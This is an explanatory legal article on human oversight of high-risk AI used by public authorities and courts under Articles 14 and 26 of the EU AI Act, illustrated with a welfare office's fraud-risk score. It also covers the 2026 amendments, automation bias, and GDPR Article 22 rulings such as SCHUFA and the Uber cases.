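# Human oversight of AI in public authorities and courts under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and the competence it requires

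## What is human oversight, and which public bodies does the rule bind?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system in use, understand it well enough to notice when it goes wrong, and can disregard its output or switch it off. Article 14 of the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires this oversight for systems in certain sensitive fields, including policing, welfare, migration and the courts. Article 26 requires the body using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

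### One benefit file, one score

Suppose a case handler in a municipal welfare office opens a housing-benefit file and finds a fraud-risk score of 83 out of 100 next to the claimant's name. The score comes from a machine-learning model, a program that derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. Its developers took several thousand old files in which investigators had recorded whether they found fraud, and ran a procedure that adjusted the model's numerical weights until the fraudulent files tended to score high and the honest ones low. Such a model can do well on average and still give one claimant a high score for reasons that nobody in the office can name. The European Commission, in its overview *AI Act*, cites this difficulty as one reason for the law, because people who cannot find out why a system made a prediction struggle to judge whether it has unfairly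 disadvantaged someone, such as an applicant for a public benefit.

The case handler's tool is a decision-support system, which gives a score or recommendation to a person who takes the formal decision. The Act assigns duties by role. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, here the welfare office. An office that commissions a model and runs it under its own name is both. The overseer is the natural person the deployer assigns to oversight, here perhaps the case handler.

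The case handler can override the score, that is, disregard, change or reverse it, but may not do so. With forty files waiting and a supervisor who may ask why a claim that scored 83 went through, the handler can easily open an investigation based on the score alone. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

Oversight need not happen at the case handler's desk, though. People who write about it usually distinguish these arrangements:

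- **Human in the loop.** A person approves each output before it has any effect, as the case handler does when deciding whether to investigate.
- **Human on the loop.** A person monitors the running system and steps in when something looks wrong. A team leader might follow the weekly figures, see that flags in one district have doubled, and suspend scoring there.
- **Human in command.** A person or body decides whether to use the system at all, for which benefits, and when to give it up. In a city this might be the head of the agency or the elected council.

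What people can notice depends on their role. A case handler may know that a claimant's odd-looking address is a women's shelter, but cannot tell from a single file that the model flags single parents twice as often as other claimants. A team leader can find that out if someone counts the flags for each group. Neither can normally decide that the city should stop scoring its residents.

### Which public uses count as high-risk

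The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. At the highest level, it bans nine practices outright, including social scoring and predicting that an individual will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Authorities may use systems at the second level, called high-risk, but only under the Act's strictest rules for permitted uses, including Article 14. Systems at the third level are subject only to transparency duties, such as telling a chatbot's users that they are dealing with a machine. The Act imposes hardly any duties for the remaining systems, which make up most AI.

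A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. Annex III matters most for officials and judges.

| Area in Annex III | Uses that count as high-risk |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; sorting them by sensitive traits; recognising emotions |
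| Education | Deciding on admission; assessing learning; judging what level of education suits a person; watching for cheating in tests |
| Essential services | Evaluating eligibility for public benefits; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them; ranking emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Estimating the risk that someone will offend, reoffend or become a victim; lie detectors; assessing the reliability of evidence; profiling in investigations |
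| Migration, asylum and borders | Lie detectors; assessing the risk posed by people who want to enter or stay; helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people, except in checks of travel documents |
| Justice | Helping judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to the facts |

The remaining areas are critical infrastructure and employment. A ministry that uses an AI system to rank job applicants therefore falls under Annex III as an employer. The justice entry also covers systems meant to influence elections.

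The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation and still subject to change, give the most detailed reading of the list so far. On this reading, the case handler's presence does not change the classification. In one example, which closely resembles the file described above, a system searches benefit applications for signs of fraud and flags some of them, and a human case handler then works out whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission counts this system as high-risk because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. A provider cannot avoid the strict rules just by requiring a person to look at each output, because the law demands human oversight of high-risk systems, and that oversight cannot also prove that a system is harmless.

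In the Commission's view, the list's entry on benefits does not cover a tool that only works out which office should handle an application, or one that assesses claims from companies. Tax remission does not count as a benefit here, even if it leaves people with more money. The Act also excludes systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A program that only executes rules people have written out in full is generally not an "AI system" under the Act.

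Outsourcing does not remove a system from the Annex III list. Where Annex III refers to public authorities, it also covers those who act on their behalf. The European Commission takes this to mean private parties to whom an authority has delegated an activity, or whose support it has requested in specific cases. An accounting firm that screens its clients for money laundering because the law requires it to is acting on its own behalf, so its system falls outside the law-enforcement entry.

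### The exemption for minor tasks, and why profiling never qualifies

Some software is used in a sensitive procedure without influencing its outcome. Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system with a purpose listed in Annex III as not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions. The Commission's draft gives examples for each condition.

- **It performs a narrow procedural task.** Scanning visa files, converting them to text and filing them under fixed headings qualifies. Marking documents as more or less useful does not, because that is already a value judgement.
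- **It improves the result of finished human work.** A tool may point out contradictions in a completed decision. It may not put forward a substantially different one.
- **It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** A quality-control tool may compare completed eligibility checks with earlier ones, provided that a person properly reviews any discrepancy before anyone changes the original assessment.
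- **It performs a preparatory task.** A tool may supply the case handler with the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, but not with a recommendation on the case.

A small difference in what a tool does can decide whether it is exempt. A chatbot that tells a case handler the age of an applicant for healthcare benefits can be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision. The Commission would also exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for these decisions, on the ground that the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This seems the weakest of the examples, because it assumes that a busy official with a fluent summary on the screen will still read the original reports, and automation bias makes that less likely.

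Providers make this assessment themselves and must document it and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The 2026 amendment removed the summary of the provider's grounds from the database entry. Splitting a system into harmless-looking modules does not help a provider, because the European Commission treats modules that jointly influence a decision as a single system.

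An Annex III system that profiles people cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3). The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data-protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of a natural person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. The exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence the outcome, whereas profiling produces a judgement or prediction about the person whose case is open. Legislators therefore treated profiling in an Annex III use as always posing a significant risk, with no case-by-case test.

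The fraud-risk score meets all three elements, so its provider could not claim the exemption even if it called the score "preparatory". A customs system that rates a shipment's risk from its routing and container data evaluates goods, so it does not profile anyone. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody uses the sorting to predict or conclude something about them.

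### From ethics guidelines to binding law

The terms "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command" entered EU policy through a group of experts appointed by the Commission in 2018. Their voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019 listed "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements. The experts also warned that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators around the world stayed with ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU opted for binding rules.

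The Commission proposed those rules in April 2021. The proposal already contained an article on human oversight, but that article mainly concerned system design. A body using a high-risk system had to follow the provider's instructions and could otherwise organise oversight as it saw fit. The duty to assign competent, trained people with real authority and the Article 6(3) exemption were both added during negotiations between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments. The Act was published in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages.

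### When the duties apply

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July and postponed them by sixteen months. The timetable is now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
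| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems, including human oversight |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The December 2027 date also applies to the fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and some other deployers must carry out before they deploy most Annex III systems. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

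The last row of the table matters most to authorities that already run high-risk systems. Under Article 111(2), as amended, a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the duties begin stays outside the Act until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The law firm Orrick reads the provision the same way in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026). So if the welfare office has scored claimants since 2025 and nobody redesigns the system, the office's duty to appoint competent overseers begins in August 2030. A significant redesign in 2028 would bring the duties forward to 2028.

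The 2030 deadline was already in the 2024 text. The amendment moved the cut-off for the grace period from August 2026 to December 2027, so systems introduced between those dates now qualify too. The recitals, which explain how to read the articles, widen the grace period slightly further by applying the cut-off to the date the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. An agency could presumably buy an unchanged copy in 2029 of a product first sold in 2027 and still have until August 2030. Separately, Article 111(1) gives AI components of the EU's own large databases on borders, visas and asylum until the end of 2030, if they were in service before August 2027.

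The Commission proposed the delay. The reasons given in the final text are that technical standards were late and that member states were late in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies that would apply the rules, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. If a provider follows an officially published standard, its system is presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management, so providers still had no harmonised standard on human oversight to follow.

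Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment is more cosmetic than real, because the Act still overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has only given itself more time. For human oversight, the amendment is indeed largely cosmetic. Parliament and Council left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, although they softened the separate duty to promote AI literacy among staff, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. They also told the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, which may help a small municipality more than the extra months do.

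The people these systems score can also object to the delay. Late standards are a good reason not to punish a provider for guessing wrong about a technical detail, but a weaker reason to postpone a deployer's duty to choose a competent person, train them and give them the authority to overrule the system, since a welfare office can do most of that without a standard. A claimant flagged by an older, unchanged system in 2029 may have no overseer appointed under the Act, and would then have to rely on data-protection and administrative law to find out whether anyone really checked the score.

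## What must an overseer be able to do under Article 14?

Article 14 lists five things an overseer must be able to do: understand and monitor the system, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system. It requires the provider to deliver a system that makes all this possible. The deployer must then find people who can do it, as Article 26 requires.

### What people oversee, and when

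Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, asked what people would oversee under the Commission's 2021 proposal, when they would do it, and who would be responsible. In the adopted AI Act, the opening paragraphs of *Article 14* cover the first two questions, and Article 26 covers most of the third.

Article 14(1) requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that natural persons can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Even a careful check before launch is therefore not enough, and neither is a second program that monitors the first, because people must carry out the oversight. The word "effectively" is important in later legal argument, since it suggests that oversight has to work and not merely exist on an organisation chart.

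Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Fundamental rights include non-discrimination and the right to an effective remedy. A case handler therefore needs to check more than whether the fraud score is accurate, because an accurate score may still rest on something the office must not hold against a claimant. Paragraph 2 also covers misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. A likely example is a handler who treats a high fraud score as proof and stops the rent payments without investigating.

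Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use, and allows two kinds of measures. The provider builds some into the system where technically feasible, for example a screen that hides the score until the handler has read the file. It identifies others for the deployer to carry out, for example a monthly count of flags by district. Either kind can suffice without the other, and the provider chooses the measures in both cases. Enqvist warned that the proposal trusted providers too much to secure the infrastructure for oversight, and the adopted wording still gives grounds for that criticism.

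### The five abilities, applied to a score of 83

Paragraph 4 lists what an overseer must be able to do. An example is again the case handler at the welfare office, who is looking at a housing-benefit claim with a fraud-risk score of 83.

Point (a) covers understanding what the system can and cannot do, and monitoring it for anomalies. The handler would have to know that the model learned from old investigation files, so it is best at recognising the kinds of fraud that investigators used to find. If investigators visited some districts more than others, its scores may reflect that. The handler should also know roughly how often the system is wrong, and for which claimants the developers had few examples, perhaps the self-employed. Monitoring requires less theoretical knowledge. Suppose the municipal register changes its format and the model starts to read every missing rent contract as a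 rent of zero. Scores jump overnight, and a handler who remembers that an 83 used to be rare will notice that half of Monday's files are above 80.

Under point (b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output. The Act stresses this for systems that, like the fraud score, give information or recommendations to a human decision-maker. The handler has to know that the score can influence how they read the rest of the file, and has to keep this in mind long after the training. The Act prescribes no technique for this, but a handler might write down a first view of the claim before looking at the score.

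Point (c) requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly. A score of 83 out of 100 need not mean an 83 per cent chance of fraud. Suppose the office handles 10,000 claims a year, of which 200 are fraudulent, and 160 of those 200 score above 80. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the 9,800 honest claimants, or 490 people, score above 80; this percentage is the system's false-positive rate. Then 650 files score above 80, and only 160 of them, about one in four, involve fraud. A handler who knows this will understand that a claimant with a high score is probably honest.

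Under Article 14, overseers should also take account of the interpretation tools available. The provider of the fraud score might include a panel showing which factors raised the score most, such as three changes of address in two years. The handler then has to understand that frequent moves correlated with fraud in the old files but are no evidence that this claimant lied. People fleeing a violent partner also move a lot.

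Under point (d), the handler must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the score, or to disregard, override or reverse it. The software therefore needs a way to close a flagged file without an investigation and, if a high score has already frozen a payment, a way to release the money. Article 14 does not require overseers to give reasons for overriding a score or for following one. If an office demands written reasons only for overrides, following the score becomes the easier choice, so the office would do better to ask for a line of explanation either way.

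Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state. A stop button suits a factory robot better than a score that a server computes overnight. For the welfare office, a safe state would presumably mean that staff keep processing claims without scores and that nobody's rent money is interrupted because the system was halted.

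One person need not do all of this equally well. The Act refers to "natural persons" in the plural, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The office could therefore have its case handlers interpret and override scores, while a team leader watches the weekly figures and has the authority to suspend scoring. But it must make sure that every task is covered. If the handlers assume that the team leader is checking for odd patterns, and the team leader assumes that the handlers would report any, nobody is doing the monitoring that point (a) describes.

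### How far "as appropriate and proportionate" limits the duty

The provider must enable each of the five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". A system that suspends payments automatically needs a control that stops it immediately. A tool that produces one list of files each night hardly needs an emergency switch, because the office can stop it by not running it the next evening. Likewise, a provider need not build an elaborate explanation panel for a score that depends on four easily understood facts.

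Proportionality can also raise the requirements. A wrong flag on a housing-benefit file can lead to someone losing their home, which justifies better error figures, clearer screens and more time per file than a low-stakes tool would need. Paragraph 1 still requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so a provider would struggle to justify as proportionate leaving the handler unaware of what a score of 83 means.

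The problem is that the provider applies the test first, usually long before a particular office has installed the system. A market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) or a court may later disagree, but by then the office may have scored thousands of claimants.

### What the provider supplies and what the deployer supplies

RTR, the Austrian regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications, says in its guidance *Deployer obligations* that providers are responsible for the basic implementation of oversight tools, and deployers then assign competent, trained and authorised people to use them. For the fraud score, these duties might be divided like this.

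| Ability | The provider supplies | The welfare office supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Purpose, error rates and known risks, in writing | Training on that material; regular figures on flags |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Warnings and a screen design that does not push the handler towards the score | A manageable caseload; reminders; feedback on past decisions |
| Interpret | An explanation of the scale and of any tools | Someone to ask when a score looks strange |
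| Override | A function for setting the score aside | Permission to use it without fear of blame |
| Stop | A halting procedure that leaves payments safe | A named person who may use it; a way of working without scores |

The provider's written contribution to oversight is the instructions for use. According to *Article 13* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, these must include, among other things, the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and how the provider measured it, circumstances that could endanger people's rights, and the oversight measures under Article 14. Some of the most useful items are conditional. Providers have to report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and give information for explaining or interpreting outputs only "where applicable". Without error rates by group, an overseer can hardly tell whether the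 model wrongly flags single parents more often than other claimants. It is hard to see when such figures would be inappropriate for a system that scores members of the public for fraud, but a provider could still argue otherwise under the Act's wording.

The central oversight duty on the European Commission's *Article 26* page is in paragraph 2, which requires deployers to appoint overseers with the competence, training, authority and support that the task requires. The Act doesn't define these terms. Competence and training concern what the overseer knows. Authority means that the overseer can close a file that scored 83 without first persuading a supervisor. Support presumably includes time, access to someone who understands the model, and backing when an override turns out badly. A welfare office that trains its handlers well but gives them forty flagged files a day has arguably met only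 the requirements for competence and training.

Several other paragraphs of Article 26 affect what overseers can do. To the extent that the office controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must monitor the system in line with the instructions. If it has reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use. The office therefore sometimes has a duty to use the stop procedure in Article 14, and a handler who notices something alarming needs to know whom to tell. Public authorities must also check that the system is in the EU database and may not use it if it is missing.

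Article 26(3) leaves an office free to organise its resources, but only to implement the oversight measures "indicated by the provider". If those measures are thin, nothing in the article prevents the office from adding its own or plainly requires it to.

### Does "competence" include programming?

Neither article mentions programming, statistics or a technical degree. The fullest description of the overseer's competence is in Recital 91 of the AI Act, which refers to "necessary competence, in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, training and authority". Article 3(56) defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to become aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. The definition also covers people affected by AI systems, such as benefit claimants, so being AI literate does not have to mean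 being able to write code.

According to the AI Act's *Recital 72*, instructions should be accessible and understandable in light of the "foreseeable knowledge of the target deployers", with illustrative examples where appropriate. A provider that sells to municipal welfare offices can foresee that readers will know benefit law well but very little about machine learning. If an experienced handler cannot understand the instructions, the first likely cause to check is the instructions themselves. *Recital 73* adds that systems should, as appropriate, include mechanisms that guide and inform overseers about whether, when and how to intervene.

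Technical skill can still be relevant. What competence is "necessary" depends on the task, and someone at the office has to be able to judge whether the provider's accuracy figures still hold for this city's claimants three years later. Because "target deployers" are organisations, a provider might also assume that a large agency employs a statistician who can explain the harder parts to everyone else. The fairest reading seems to be that the Act requires each overseer to be competent for the tasks the office gives them, but does not require every overseer to know how to program.

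### What the 2026 amendment left of the training duty

Article 4 contains a separate and much broader duty. It applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, whether high-risk or not, and to everyone who operates or uses them on an organisation's behalf. Under the original wording in the AI Act's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), organisations had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The amendment of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), made three changes:

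- Organisations now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". The words "ensure" and "sufficient level" are gone.
- A new sentence makes clear that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".
- The Commission and the member states must support organisations in this, the Commission must publish practical examples, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, an advisory body of member states' representatives, must adopt recommendations.

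Organisations must still take account of their staff's technical knowledge, experience and education, of the context in which they use the system, and of the people on whom they use it. The legislators' stated reasons were that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

So an authority must still do something, but the duty has become light and no longer requires it to aim for a particular result. According to the *AI literacy* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Federal Network Agency, organisations do not need standardised courses, certificates or an AI officer, and the regulator does not regularly check them in advance. The agency still recommends that they keep records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if someone comes to harm. Its suggested training covers the basics of data and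 AI, the technical and legal aspects of the systems in use, and content for particular roles, but not programming.

The amendment's new sentence limits only "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4. Legislators did not change Article 26(2), which still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence and training. A welfare office therefore could not defend an untrained overseer by arguing that Article 4 guarantees no level of AI literacy for anyone. Recital 91 is in some tension with this reading because it describes the overseer's competence in terms of an "adequate level" of the same AI literacy. But the recital concerns high-risk systems, so it fits more naturally with Article 26 than with a general duty that also covers office chatbots.

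The timing is more of a problem. Article 4 already applies, but the stronger duty in Article 26 starts in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, Article 4 is the only part of the Act that requires a welfare office to teach its case handlers anything about the score.

The same amendment allows deployers of high-risk systems, under Article 4a, to exceptionally process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously the Act gave only providers this legal basis. Other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate for the purpose, and the deployer must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. A city could use the provision to find out whether its fraud score disadvantages an ethnic minority, but the article does not require it to check.

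Another new provision lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14, where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. The provision covers only AI in regulated products, so it does not affect benefit scores, asylum tools or systems for judges that are high-risk because of Annex III.

### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

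Suppose the law allows a stadium operator to compare visitors' faces with photographs of people under a stadium ban, and the system reports a match. The operator may turn the visitor away only after two trained employees have each compared the camera image with the stored photograph and confirmed the match. Under Recital 73, the two people may work for the same organisation or for different ones, one of them may be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system to log each verification automatically. The recital does not specify how separate the two checks must be. If the second employee can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match, the log will record two verifications even though only one person may have looked closely.

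The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself, because the exception depends on the law, so it may differ between member states. The only justification Recital 73 gives is the "specificities" of these areas. A practical reason might be that officers at a border post at night, or in pursuit of a dangerous suspect, may not have a second trained colleague available. That reason is much weaker for footage that detectives examine a week after a burglary, when a second look would take a few minutes. These are also areas where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

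Police forces that benefit from the exception must still comply with the rest of Article 14, and Article 26(10) adds safeguards for searches of recorded material. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person in this way, they need authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They may never take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output, so at least one person must find another ground for the decision.

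### Why the law names only automation bias

Point (b) of Article 14 concerns automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, a systematic error in human thinking. They find it odd that the Act names only this one. Overseers may also be prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits their existing beliefs, or to algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate.

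The legislative history does not explain the choice. The clause was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. Parliament had warned that people might come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and had pointed to experiments in which AI gained more autonomy than its intended supporting role, but the final recitals do not repeat the warning. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have been prepared to tolerate human errors as long as those errors did not leave decisions to machines. On this view, legislators would worry less about a handler who wrongly dismisses a correct score than about one who follows a false score.

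This is a reasonable guess, but if a provider designs the screen to make handlers distrust every output, the office loses much of the system's value, and claimants can suffer too. For example, if a tool identifies people who qualify for a benefit they never claimed, a handler who habitually ignores it leaves those people without money they are entitled to.

### Awareness is not prevention

Point (b) requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will conclude that one sentence in the manual is enough. They argue for a stricter interpretation, under which measures against automation bias should make it less likely, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Providers should therefore check whether their warnings have any effect.

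The difference matters because awareness of automation bias does not always prevent it, and other measures might. A handler may be able to define automation bias perfectly and still approve the last ten files before the weekend without checking them. Halving the handler's caseload might reduce over-reliance without teaching the handler anything about it. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think the clause narrows the range of remedies for no good reason. They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, covering all relevant biases.

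Their stricter reading is attractive, but the wording does not require it. Article 14(2) uses the words "prevent or minimise" for risks to health, safety and rights. A provider could argue that legislators would have used similar words for automation bias, rather than "remain aware", if they had wanted to require its prevention. Until the Court of Justice of the EU decides the matter, a cautious provider would do well to plan for the stricter reading.

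### Who answers for a biased overseer?

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 places a duty on the overseer personally. If the case handler follows a bad score without thinking, any responsibility under the Act falls on the provider and the welfare office, though the handler may still face consequences under employment law.

Laux and Ruschemeier find a mismatch between those two. Only the provider has an express duty to enable awareness of automation bias, yet the bias appears at the deployer's workplace, and the deployer controls many of its causes. The psychological research they draw on lists tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, the social environment, whether people have to answer for the results of their decisions, and interface design. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the welfare office, as deployer, decides how many files each handler gets. Article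 26(2) never mentions the bias, but they conclude that, read together with Article 14, it plausibly obliges deployers to act on the causes they control. That seems right, since "necessary support" would mean little if it did not cover the working conditions that make people stop checking.

Proving a breach is harder, because one mistaken decision is rarely enough to show automation bias. The handler may have misread the file. Psychologists usually establish a bias through experiments with many decisions, and recreating an office's working conditions for a lawsuit would be slow and expensive. Proposals for testing oversight in general, such as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), range from simple checklists to costly experiments of this kind. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine the working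 conditions, the information that overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions.

Sometimes nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. In a hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider treats its system as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. An overseer might still consider the result fair, and EU non-discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. If the overseer approves the list, it is therefore open to argument whether they deferred to the system or exercised sound judgement. Court decisions are even harder to assess, because only another legal procedure can establish that a judgment was wrong.

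The welfare office's records would at least give an expert a starting point. If a handler closed forty flagged files in twenty minutes and followed the score every time, the records would suggest that the review was cursory. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If a claimant learns of the score in the eighth month, the office may already have deleted the logs.

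## When do courts accept that a human really decided?

A claimant who learns that a handler went through forty flagged files in twenty minutes may argue that the computer decided the case. The legal basis for this argument is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates the AI Act and restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

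### How Article 22 differs from Article 14

Article 22 is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) treats it as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law. A welfare office will usually need such a law, because claimants have no contract with it and can hardly refuse consent freely when they depend on the money. According to the CJEU's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the law must also contain safeguards, including measures against errors and discrimination. At a minimum, the person must have the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and challenge the decision.

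Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers to staff that oversight. Article 86, on explanations, is closer to the GDPR than either of these.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | High-risk systems | Decisions with serious effects based on the output of most Annex III systems |
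| Main duty falls on | The body responsible for the decision | The provider | The deployer |
| What the claimant gets | A ban with exceptions, and safeguards where an exception applies | No personal claim, though anyone may complain to the enforcement authority | An explanation |

An office can comply with the AI Act and still break the GDPR. Even if the provider has built a good override function and the office has trained its handlers, the office may be taking automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR if the handlers follow every score without reading the file. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto describe human intervention under the GDPR as a legal backup for when automation fails. They find it unclear why a human's presence should make a decision legitimate if that person has little power to correct it.

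The wording of Article 22 may not be final. Member state governments agreed their position on simplifying EU data-protection law in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The data-protection authority rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to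 the CJEU.

The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation and the bank generally would not have the information to give her one. The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law authorised the scoring, which it seriously doubted.

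The ruling sets no threshold for "strongly". The Court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders use the scores (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023). Other courts will therefore have to look at what officials do with a score in practice.

Such an inquiry might examine the welfare office from the earlier example, where only 160 of the 650 files with scores above 80 involve fraud. If the office stopped payments in 640 of the 650, its handlers could hardly have weighed the evidence, because a real review would have cleared most of these claimants. If the model were right 98 per cent of the time, the same rate of agreement would prove very little. Handlers therefore need to know the system's error rate to tell whether they are disagreeing with it often enough.

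### What national courts and regulators look for

Lawyers usually read "solely" to mean without meaningful human involvement, as Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) puts it. The EU's data-protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that this involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. These criteria are close to the list in Article 26 of the AI Act, so evidence that an overseer lacked competence or authority could help a claimant under both the GDPR and the AI Act.

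In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on this question in disputes between drivers and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. It classified several processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating fraud probability scores and deactivating the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud. Uber argued that its staff reviewed the deactivations, and a lower court had accepted this, but the appeal judges were not satisfied that the staff's role was more than symbolic. An authority that relies on human review should therefore expect to have to prove that its reviewers have a real role in the decision, and a job description will be weak evidence of that.

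The Dutch data-protection authority has also fined Uber, according to the compliance-training company VinciWorks. Uber's software looked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours, and could trigger a temporary deactivation. Persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority was concerned that there was no meaningful human assessment. This is a regulator's finding, not a court ruling, but it is consistent with the Amsterdam judgment.

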